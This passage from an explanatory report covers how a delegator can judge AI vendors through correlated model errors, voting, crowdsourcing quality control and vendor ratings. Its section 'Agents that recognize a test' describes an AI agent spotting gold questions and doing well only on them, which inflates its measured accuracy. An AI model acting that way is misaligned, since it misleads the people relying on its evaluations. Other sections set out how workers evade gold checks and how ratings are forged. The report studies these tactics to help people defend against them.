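Forecasting errors may overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since one surprising event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. But the higher correlation among models is a reason not to treat similar market forecasts from three of them as three independent opinions.

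### Why models fail on the same items

Models from different vendors can fail on the same jobs because some jobs are hard for all of them. Suppose two vendors' models are each wrong on 1% of easy jobs and 19% of hard ones, and half of the jobs are hard. Each model is then wrong on 10% of jobs overall. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1.8% of jobs, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee's work on separately written software.

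Difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap. The correlation in this example is only 0.09. Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each sentence pair explained 7% to 14% of the gap between what the judges' majority achieved and what independent judges would have achieved. But the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than this.

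**Shared data.** Vendors train their models on much of the same public text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training data contains factual errors, which models may repeat. The evidence that shared data makes different vendors' models fail together is mostly indirect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. This trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, and the paper suggests this is because developers used similar instruction data.

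Before instruction training, two Falcon models with different architectures but the same developer made mistakes more similar to each other's than to those of Llama or Mistral models. Training data may therefore matter more than architecture, though the comparison involved only a few models.

Two vendors may build on the same base model, as Cursor and Moonshot did. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture agreed on their errors about eight percentage points more often, and models from the same company about seven points more often. Other studies found smaller effects. In Kohli's panel, the mean correlation was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, so a delegator can't get independent errors just by choosing different vendors.

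**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested it on small programs that classify particle collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher, though it made fewer mistakes overall.

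When one language model (the student) is distilled from another (the teacher), the training method can determine whether the student picks up a particular mistake. In one experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher wrongly cut lists short in 2.25% of its answers. Students trained with one method made this mistake in about 1.5% of theirs, while students trained with another never made it in 6,400 answers. These experiments show that distillation can spread errors, but they don't show how much of the overlap in errors between commercial models it causes.

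Models from different vendors can misread an ambiguous request in the same way. In Liu's jury experiment, for example, four models named a spectral line when the answer key gave the kind of gas that produced it. The delegator can reduce such errors by writing a clearer request, but hiring another vendor may just produce the same misreading.

Faulty answer keys can also make models appear to share errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious test items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the others.

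Wrong labels can make models' errors look correlated when they aren't, and this effect is strongest for accurate models. Suppose 4% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong. Two models that err independently will appear to have an error correlation of about 0.27 if each is actually right 92% of the time, but less than 0.02 if each is right 65% of the time. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the finding that better models share more errors.

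Shared estimation bias and mistakes in the answer key probably don't explain all the errors that models have in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on estimating quantities. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but their errors were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after this trend was removed. A check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions, and leaving those out changed the average error very little.

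### Why studies of voting disagree

How useful a majority vote looks depends on whether a study compares it with the group's average member or its best. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and their majority 72.0% of the time, but the best judge alone reached 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models did worse than the best model, with 84.3% of questions right compared with 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

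Comparing a majority vote with the best model in the group is fair only if the delegator knows which vendor's model is best. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models, and the majority vote beat the best model in 10% of the groups. Kim picked the best model using the same questions that were used to score the vote. When Kim instead picked it using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the vote won in about 19% of groups.

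Weak models can also outvote a strong one. Across 455 groups of three models, Chen found that the majority answer was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best member's on a hard test. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three attempts by the best model by 2.7 points on average.

How often models share errors also depends on the task. Two models solving a problem can reach different wrong answers, but two models that misjudge whether an answer is right always agree, because there is only one wrong verdict. This may help explain why Liu's jury gained 20 percentage points on competition mathematics while Kohli's judges gained almost nothing. The baselines also differed, since Liu compared the jury with repeated attempts by a single model, not with the jury's best member.

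Fixed options make wrong answers more likely to coincide, but they also make it less likely that every model is wrong, because models can guess correctly. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 0.6%. Out of 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of the same questions without options, ten questions (12.7%) received no correct answers.

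AI judges graded these open answers, and the co-failure rate ranged from 4% to 24% depending on how many judges had to accept an answer, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Still, a near-zero rate on a multiple-choice test should give little reassurance to a delegator ordering a report, because a report has no list of options to guess from.

In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, whether voting helped again depends on the baseline. Voting beat the average program but could not improve on the programs that never failed.

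### Estimating shared error from a graded sample

A delegator can measure shared error on its own kind of work:

1. It collects about 200 jobs like the ones it plans to hand out, with answers it trusts. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled down at about this number.
2. It gives the same jobs to every candidate vendor and records which answers are wrong and which wrong answers match.
3. It rechecks any job that every vendor failed, in case the answer key is wrong or the request was unclear.
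4. Using half of the jobs, it compares the majority's accuracy for each group it could afford with that of the best single vendor.
5. It tests its choice on the other half. Otherwise it may pick a group that was merely lucky.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) splits its test items in this way to decide how many votes to require. A delegator that would lose far more from a false acceptance than from a false rejection might require the models from all the vendors to agree.

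Even 200 jobs give only a rough estimate of the co-failure rate. If every vendor fails on the same ten jobs, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9%. The lower end of that interval limits how much a group of vendors is likely to help. If the best vendor is right 90% of the time, choosing among the vendors' answers is unlikely to be right more than 97.6% of the time, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. The delegator can compare that limit with the cost of the extra vendors to decide whether to hire a group at all, before building any system to combine their work.

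The delegator should choose a second vendor by looking at which jobs each candidate gets wrong. Suppose vendor A is wrong on 20 of 200 yes-or-no jobs. Vendor B is wrong on 22, including 18 of A's 20. Vendor C is wrong on 30, including only six of A's. B is more accurate than C, but comparing A with B would reveal only two of A's errors, while comparing A with C would reveal 14. Comparing A with C would also require more review, because they disagree on 38 jobs, while A and B disagree on only six.

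In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. For correlated errors, they propose adding one model at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers add the most information to those of the models already chosen. On two sets of questions and one set of film reviews, this method did better than choosing the most accurate models.

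Choosing vendors only for their differences can favor less accurate models. One common diversity measure counts the items on which at least one of two models is wrong. Kim found that ranking groups of three models from most to least diverse by this measure nearly matched ranking them from least to most accurate.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar tradeoff when AI judges chose the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of 11 stronger and weaker models was worth 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. On a second set of questions, the mixed group was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The delegator should therefore measure the majority's accuracy instead of just maximizing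 effective votes.

The graded sample can also show whether an AI checker misses the same errors as a vendor's models. Goel and colleagues had a Qwen model grade other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

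Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses the vendor's errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. If it misses 30% of the vendor's errors and 15% of the others, the ratio is 2, and the delegator should look for a different checker.

These estimates can go out of date when a vendor changes its model. The sample may also be too easy, since jobs with known answers are often ones that somebody has already solved. The delegator can address both problems by sending some new jobs to all the vendors, checking the results closely, and adding those jobs to the sample.

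## Lessons from quality control in crowdsourced work

Long before companies sold AI agents, researchers and businesses paid strangers to do short online jobs such as labeling photos or answering surveys. On platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a requester posts the work, often thousands of items at a time, and sees the answers but not how workers arrived at them. A worker banned under one name may come back under another. Requesters have therefore spent about two decades on much the same problem that a delegator faces, and workers have found ways around most of their solutions.

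### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the requester mixes in with the real work. A worker's accuracy on gold questions gives an estimate of their accuracy on the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform. A new worker took a quiz of ten gold questions and then saw pages each with nine real items and one gold question. Anyone who scored below 70% on the gold questions lost the job.

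If a worker answers each of *n* gold questions correctly with probability *p*, and the pass mark is *m*, then

chance of passing = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. Ten questions turn out to be too few to tell a good worker from a mediocre one:

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Worker who is right 90% of the time passes | Worker who is right 70% of the time passes |
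|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99% | 65% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |
| 41 | 34 | 95% | 5% |

Keeping both kinds of mistake below 5% requires at least 41 test questions. A sequential test like those described earlier would need about half as many on average. In the typical job that Checco and colleagues describe, a worker sees at most 19.

Adding gold questions is expensive because experts usually write them. Each one needs a single clear answer and has to look like the real items. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions in one job from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to its cost.

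### How workers can find the gold questions

Requesters keep the gold set small and reuse it, so each gold question comes up more often than each real one. In the typical job that Checco and colleagues describe, there are 2,000 real items and 100 gold questions, and three workers answer each real item. Each gold question appears about 14 times if workers complete nine pages each, and about 73 times if they complete one.

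Workers who pool what they see can exploit this difference. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that turns each item into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which counts the fingerprints and flags items that appear unusually often. Similar items have similar fingerprints, so changing a few words or numbers in a gold question doesn't hide it.

In a simulation of the attack, based on the records of a real job with 336 workers, those who answered only the flagged items carefully could often finish in a fifth of the time and still average above 70% on the gold questions. In a simulation of a second, larger job, workers saved about half their time. Both simulations assumed that everyone used the plug-in. If only one worker in ten did, the savings would be negligible.

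A live test with 244 workers was more encouraging for requesters. Workers who got accurate flags spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and average accuracy rose from 79% to 87%. But the workers knew the requester had supplied the plug-in, so they may have behaved better than a group using one secretly.

Always showing the gold question that workers had seen least often made no significant difference to the attack. A requester can also look for workers who rush through the ordinary items, but this penalizes people who are simply fast, and a cheating worker can avoid detection by waiting before submitting.

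### Estimating error rates without known answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene were interested in errors in patient records, but their method works for any group of people who classify the same items. The full model estimates how often each worker gives each answer for each possible true answer, so it can detect someone who always says yes. The example below uses a simpler version in which each worker has a single accuracy and the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

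Suppose five workers say whether each of six product reviews reports a fault:

| Worker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| E | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

One round of the calculation goes like this:

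1. Treat the majority answers as correct for now. A and B then have an accuracy of 5/6, C and D have 4/6, and E has 3/6.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each answer is. For review 6, "no" would mean that A and B are right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of (5/6)² × (2/6)² × (3/6), or 3.9%. "Yes" would mean the reverse, with a probability of (1/6)² × (4/6)² × (3/6), or 0.6%. "No" is therefore 6.25 times as likely, which gives it a probability of 86%.
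3. Estimate the accuracies again, using these probabilities instead of the majority answers. A and B rise to 94%, C and D fall to 54%, and E falls to 35%.

The requester repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. The majority said yes to review 6, but the method gives the answer of the two workers who were more consistent on the other reviews. A real estimate would need many more than six items.

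The calculation of workers' accuracy assumes that they make mistakes independently. If two workers always agree, their agreement counts as evidence that both are accurate. But they could be one person with two accounts, or two people copying from each other. Workers who copy can therefore raise their own estimated accuracy and lower that of honest workers who disagree with them.

### Paying for answers that are informative about other people's

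The Dawid-Skene model gives workers no reason to make an effort. Paying them for agreeing with one another provides an incentive, but it can discourage honest reports of anything unusual. If 10% of products have a fault and a careful worker judges each product correctly 80% of the time, most apparent faults are mistakes. A worker who sees an apparent fault should expect a second careful worker to report it only 38% of the time, so a worker paid for agreement would do better to report no fault.

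Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution in 2005, known as peer prediction. The requester uses each worker's report to predict what a second worker will say about the same item, and pays the first worker according to how good the prediction was. In the example, a report of a fault leads to a prediction of 38% that the second worker will report one too, and a report of no fault leads to a prediction of 22%. The payment in dollars could be

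1 − (outcome − prediction)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the second worker reports a fault and 0 otherwise. A worker who saw a fault then expects 76.3 cents for reporting it and 73.5 cents for hiding it. A worker who saw none expects 83.1 cents for saying so and 80.2 cents for inventing one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone else is careful and honest. The requester needs to know the probabilities in advance, and three cents may not be enough to pay for a careful look.

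The scheme also has bad equilibria. If nobody looks at the products and everyone reports no fault, each worker earns 95.3 cents, compared with an average of 81.3 cents when everyone is honest. A worker who reports a fault when the others don't earns only 85.2 cents.

Later designs pay for agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items, so workers who always give the same answer earn nothing. Careful workers in the example would score 0.68 − 0.615, or about 0.065. But suppose workers all report a fault whenever a product's description is longer than 100 words, which is true of half the products. They then always agree on the same item and agree on different items half the time, so they score 0.5, and any other shared shortcut can outscore careful work in the same way.

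The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the requester to know any probabilities. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

and a second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If 35% say no and the typical prediction for "no" was 25%, that answer earns ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34. If 65% say yes and the typical prediction was 74%, "yes" earns −0.13. The capital is Harrisburg, so the scoring favors the right answer even though most people got it wrong. People who know the capital also know that many others don't, which is why "no" is more common than people predict.

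Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough respondents, they start from the same beliefs, and each treats their own opinion as evidence about what others think. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the answers, but some give the same score, such as one in which everyone swaps yes and no. A group that controls many accounts can also agree on an answer while predicting that few people will give it. This makes the answer look surprisingly common, though it somewhat lowers the group's prediction scores.

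### Workers who use language models

A worker can now pass the job to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of workers did so on a text summarization task. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share roughly in half.

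The most direct recent measurement gives a much lower figure for ordinary work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. About 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

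Rates of suspected AI use vary widely between platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

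Estimates conflict on how common fully automated survey respondents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms tested. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool it used. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), 6% to 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

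Requesters often have to rely on indirect signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and nearly two-thirds of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected took longer than the others, a median of 607 seconds compared with 372, though this difference could be due to chance.

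Xu and Malkin also found that the suspected AI answers were more similar to one another than the other answers were. If several workers use the same chatbot, they will agree even when it is wrong. The Dawid-Skene model would then overestimate their accuracy, and a scheme that pays workers for agreeing would reward them.

A delegator that gives work to an AI has no reason to object to AI use as such, but it should worry more that a hidden change in method rarely affected payment. Sehgal and colleagues report that requesters approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Requesters also paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions were known to forbid AI.

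### Agents that recognize a test

A delegator can test an agent much more thoroughly than a requester can test a person. It takes about 2,600 gold questions to distinguish an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 88% of the time, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. Few people would answer that many, but an agent that charged five cents per question would answer them all for $130.

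An agent's score on gold questions is useful only if the agent treats them like real jobs. Suppose it recognizes 80% of them and gets 95% of those right, but is right only 70% of the time on everything else. Its test score will be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%, while its accuracy on real jobs is 70%. Adding more gold questions would make the 90% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 70%.

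An agent or its vendor could recognize a gold question because it comes from a published benchmark in the model's training data, or because it has one clear answer and none of the unresolved details of a real job. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models recognized that they were being evaluated, which suggests that this concern is realistic. A vendor could also notice that a question repeats, since it already receives every request its customers send, whereas crowdworkers need a shared server to count how often an item appears.

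The delegator can make gold questions harder to recognize by building them from its own past jobs and using each one only once. Random spot checks chosen after delivery, as described earlier, avoid the problem altogether. About 41 checks are enough to tell 70% accuracy from 90%, so they would probably expose the agent in the example.

Checking 41 labels takes minutes, but checking 41 market reports could take months. The delegator could instead check 41 claims from one report, but errors in the same report often have a common cause, such as a bad source. The delegator would therefore learn less about the agent than by checking 41 claims from different reports.

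### Estimating the reliability of models without known answers

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied a simple form of the Dawid-Skene model to nine small language models. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice. The method estimated each model's accuracy, *π*, from the pattern of agreement alone and gave its vote a weight of

ln(*mπ* / (1 − *π*)),

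where *m* is the number of competing answers. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives. The table shows the share of questions each method got right:

| Method | One answer per model | Eight answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Weights estimated without known answers | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Weights based on known answers | 73.0% | 76.2% |
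| Best single model | 75.0% | 75.3% |

Weights estimated without known answers worked about as well as weights estimated with them. But when each model gave only one answer, the best model alone did better than any of the votes. A delegator may be able to identify the best model without an answer key. Rozza and colleagues also tested two similar methods, which ranked the models in almost exactly the right order. These methods overestimated the models' accuracy by an average of 10 and 14 percentage points, so a delegator could use them to choose a vendor but not to judge how often that vendor is wrong.

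This overestimate probably arose in part because the models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. The main method also assigned its answers an average confidence of 99%, though only 77% of them were right.

The gain from weighting may also be smaller for commercial vendors, because these nine models varied widely in accuracy, from 24% to 75%. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) uses a simple majority vote of 11 models instead. It cites earlier studies in which majority voting did better than the Dawid-Skene model with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. It then scores each model by how often it agrees with the majority, so a model gets credit for making the same mistake as most of the others.

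A delegator is more likely to hire three vendors than nine. In groups of three models, Rozza and colleagues' method was on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. A variant that gave less weight to the repeated answers failed badly in 58 of 84 such groups, with an average accuracy of 16%, because it estimated that every model was worse than guessing. The delegator can spot this failure without an answer key, because the method's answers will contradict most of the majority's answers.

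A single accuracy figure can also be misleading when jobs differ. One of the nine models was right on 77% of the multiple-choice questions and 58% of the arithmetic problems, while another was right on 38% and 74%. The delegator therefore needs a separate estimate for each type of job, and each estimate requires many items that several vendors have all completed. Rozza and colleagues used 780 questions at a time. To get that many items from a dozen market reports, a delegator would have to split the reports into hundreds of claims, many of which would appear in only one vendor's report.

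## Vendor ratings and how they fail

Estimating a vendor's accuracy takes dozens of checked jobs, which a delegator with only one job to hand out doesn't have. A rating system can help by collecting verdicts from any other customers the vendor has had. Ratings help predict how good the vendor's next artifact will be, and they punish bad work because a vendor with a poor score loses customers. A rating can serve one of these purposes without the other. For example, a vendor that is about to close may have an accurate rating that no longer gives it a reason to be careful.

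### When future business keeps a vendor honest

Suppose a vendor makes a profit of *π* on each honest job and could gain an extra *g* by cheating on one. Let *δ* be the chance that the vendor gets another job after this one. Its future honest jobs are then worth *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + …, which adds up to *δπ*/(1 − *δ*). If cheating leads to a ruinous rating with probability *q*, honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *qδπ*/(1 − *δ*).

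In the earlier example, a vendor could save $20 on a literature review if its agent didn't read the sources. If an honest review earns $10 and *δ* is 0.9, the vendor's future business is worth $90. The threat of losing that business is enough to deter the shortcut if customers always notice it. But if they notice it only 8% of the time, as in that example, the expected loss is $7.20. Customers would have to detect and report at least 22% of the shortcuts to deter the vendor.

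A better reputation doesn't always make a vendor more honest. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles its customers' money. As its reputation improves, customers entrust it with more, which increases both its future fees and the amount it could steal. Let *f* be the agent's fee as a share of the money it handles, and *θ* the share it could steal. If reputations change slowly, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when

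*θ* > *f*/(1 − *δ*).

The paper's simulations use a fee of 6% and a theft of 70%. When *δ* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 60%, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. When *δ* is 0.95, it is 120%, so a better reputation makes theft less tempting.

### How little ten good ratings establish

The simplest estimate of quality uses only the number of good jobs, *G*, and bad jobs, *B*. If the delegator starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance that the next job will be good is

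(*G* + 1) / (*G* + *B* + 2).

| Record | Chance that the next job is good | Success rate is 95% likely to be above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 0 bad | 92% | 76% |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 83% | 64% |
| 100 good, 0 bad | 99% | 97% |
| 95 good, 5 bad | 94% | 90% |

A vendor that has done ten good jobs could easily still be wrong on one job in five. If a directory lists 1,000 vendors that are each right 80% of the time, about 107 of them will have a perfect record after ten jobs. A delegator that sorts the directory by rating will see those 107 at the top.

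Evidence from eBay is more encouraging. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behavior to data from the site and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But sorting sellers into types takes less evidence than measuring an error rate, and an eBay buyer can usually tell whether the right item arrived.

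The formula also treats all jobs and all ratings alike. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) points out that an agent's skill at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another, and that the checks behind ratings range from quick automated tests to expensive expert review. Chishti proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task, with a note of how the work was checked. Ten good ratings for bug fixes would then not count as evidence of skill at security audits.

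### What went wrong in human marketplaces

**Inflation.** *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards, though buyers may also have become more satisfied. It argues that raters lower their standards because giving bad feedback has drawbacks for them, and future customers decide what counts as bad. Once most sellers have five stars, four stars can hurt a seller, so a buyer who wants to avoid trouble gives five. Raters were candid when the marketplace introduced a private feedback system, but scores began to inflate when that feedback suddenly became public.

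**Retaliation.** A customer may also fear that leaving a bad rating will bring one in return. In the 1999 version of *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared reprisals. They also describe a buyer who received a refund larger than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. These are only anecdotes, but a remote agent's vendor could similarly refuse a critical customer's next job, raise the price or offer a refund in exchange for silence.

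**New identities.** A vendor with a bad rating can come back under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else. In its model, players meet at random, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. When players can't change their names, they can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round.

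When players can freely change names, a cheater can avoid that punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players can still cooperate if newcomers first accept bad treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than this. If 10% of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the best average score falls from 1 to about 0.95. Much of this loss falls on honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheaters.

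A delegator can discourage cheaters from returning under new names by giving new vendors smaller jobs, lower pay and closer checks. An entry fee for each new name has a similar effect, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheater may keep out honest vendors with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one certified pseudonym for each marketplace. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without learning what it is. If the vendors are companies, the intermediary would also have to check whether any of them share an owner.

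In the *Harvesting Ratings* model, customers rate value for money and can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a low price. A low-quality newcomer can therefore charge little at first to collect good ratings for later.

A vendor can also do small jobs well and then cheat on a large one. Suppose it completes 50 jobs at $10 each and then delivers a worthless result for $5,000. Its rating is perfect before the large job. Afterwards, the rating is still 98% if every job counts equally, but 9% if jobs are weighted by price. Weighting by price helps later customers, but the one who paid $5,000 needed to know beforehand that the vendor had never done a job worth more than $10.

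### A public registry full of suspect reviews

Ratings are useful only if they come from real customers. One party can create many false identities, known as Sybil identities, and use them to praise its own agent.

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. One registry holds agents' identities and another holds ratings. The standard also defines a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet in use on the main networks in mid-May.

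Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, covering about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most registrations appeared to be placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers that shared a funder:

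| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Sharing a funder doesn't prove that two accounts have the same owner, since an exchange or employer may send money to many people. But other evidence also suggests automation. The largest groups moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

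Reputations are easy to forge because people can rate an agent without having hired it. The agent's registered owner and operator are not allowed to rate it, but the owner can do so from a new account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that customers normally use for these agents.

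If scores go up to 100, an agent with *n* ratings that average *m* can reach an average of *τ* by adding

*n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. The registry doesn't actually limit scores to 100, so one extreme rating can have any effect its author wants. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought that down to zero.

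The money at stake was also small. The median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received 70 cents, though that is still 259 times the cost of forging a rating. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against averaging all ratings and expect other services to filter them, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system needed to judge reviewers didn't yet exist. Their proposed fixes include requiring evidence of a real transaction, limiting each reviewer's influence and using the median instead of the mean.

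### Ratings based on payments

Anduin avoids written reviews and rates vendors by who has paid them. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, developed it at Circle Research using records from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. It works roughly as follows:

1. Anduin lists the vendors that the delegator has already paid.
2. It finds other customers of those vendors.
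3. It looks at which new vendors those customers have paid, and gives each new vendor a score.

In one version, each of the other customers adds to the new vendor's score. The amount a customer adds can't exceed what that customer has paid the new vendor. It also can't exceed the customer's overlap with the delegator, which is the smaller of their two payments to each vendor they share, added up. Suppose the delegator has paid vendor P $4. One customer has paid $8 to P and $8 to the new vendor, but adds only 4 because the delegator has paid P only $4. Another has paid $1 to each and adds 1, so the score is 5.

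A dishonest vendor can invent customers and have them pay it millions, losing only the transaction fees. But the invented customers also have to pay P, and the vendor doesn't get that money back. To get a score of 5, the vendor has to spend at least $5 at businesses it doesn't control, however many identities it creates.

The researchers tested Anduin on 813 buyers that later paid a new vendor. Its best version put the vendor the buyer actually chose at the top of the list in 22.8% of cases, out of an average of 381 candidates. Counting shared customers did about as well, at 23.2%. But an attacker could have reached the top of all 813 buyers' lists for $358 under that method, compared with $8,259 under Anduin, which was 20% of what those buyers had spent. Targeting one buyer costs much less. For example, reaching the top of the list for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would have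 cost $291.

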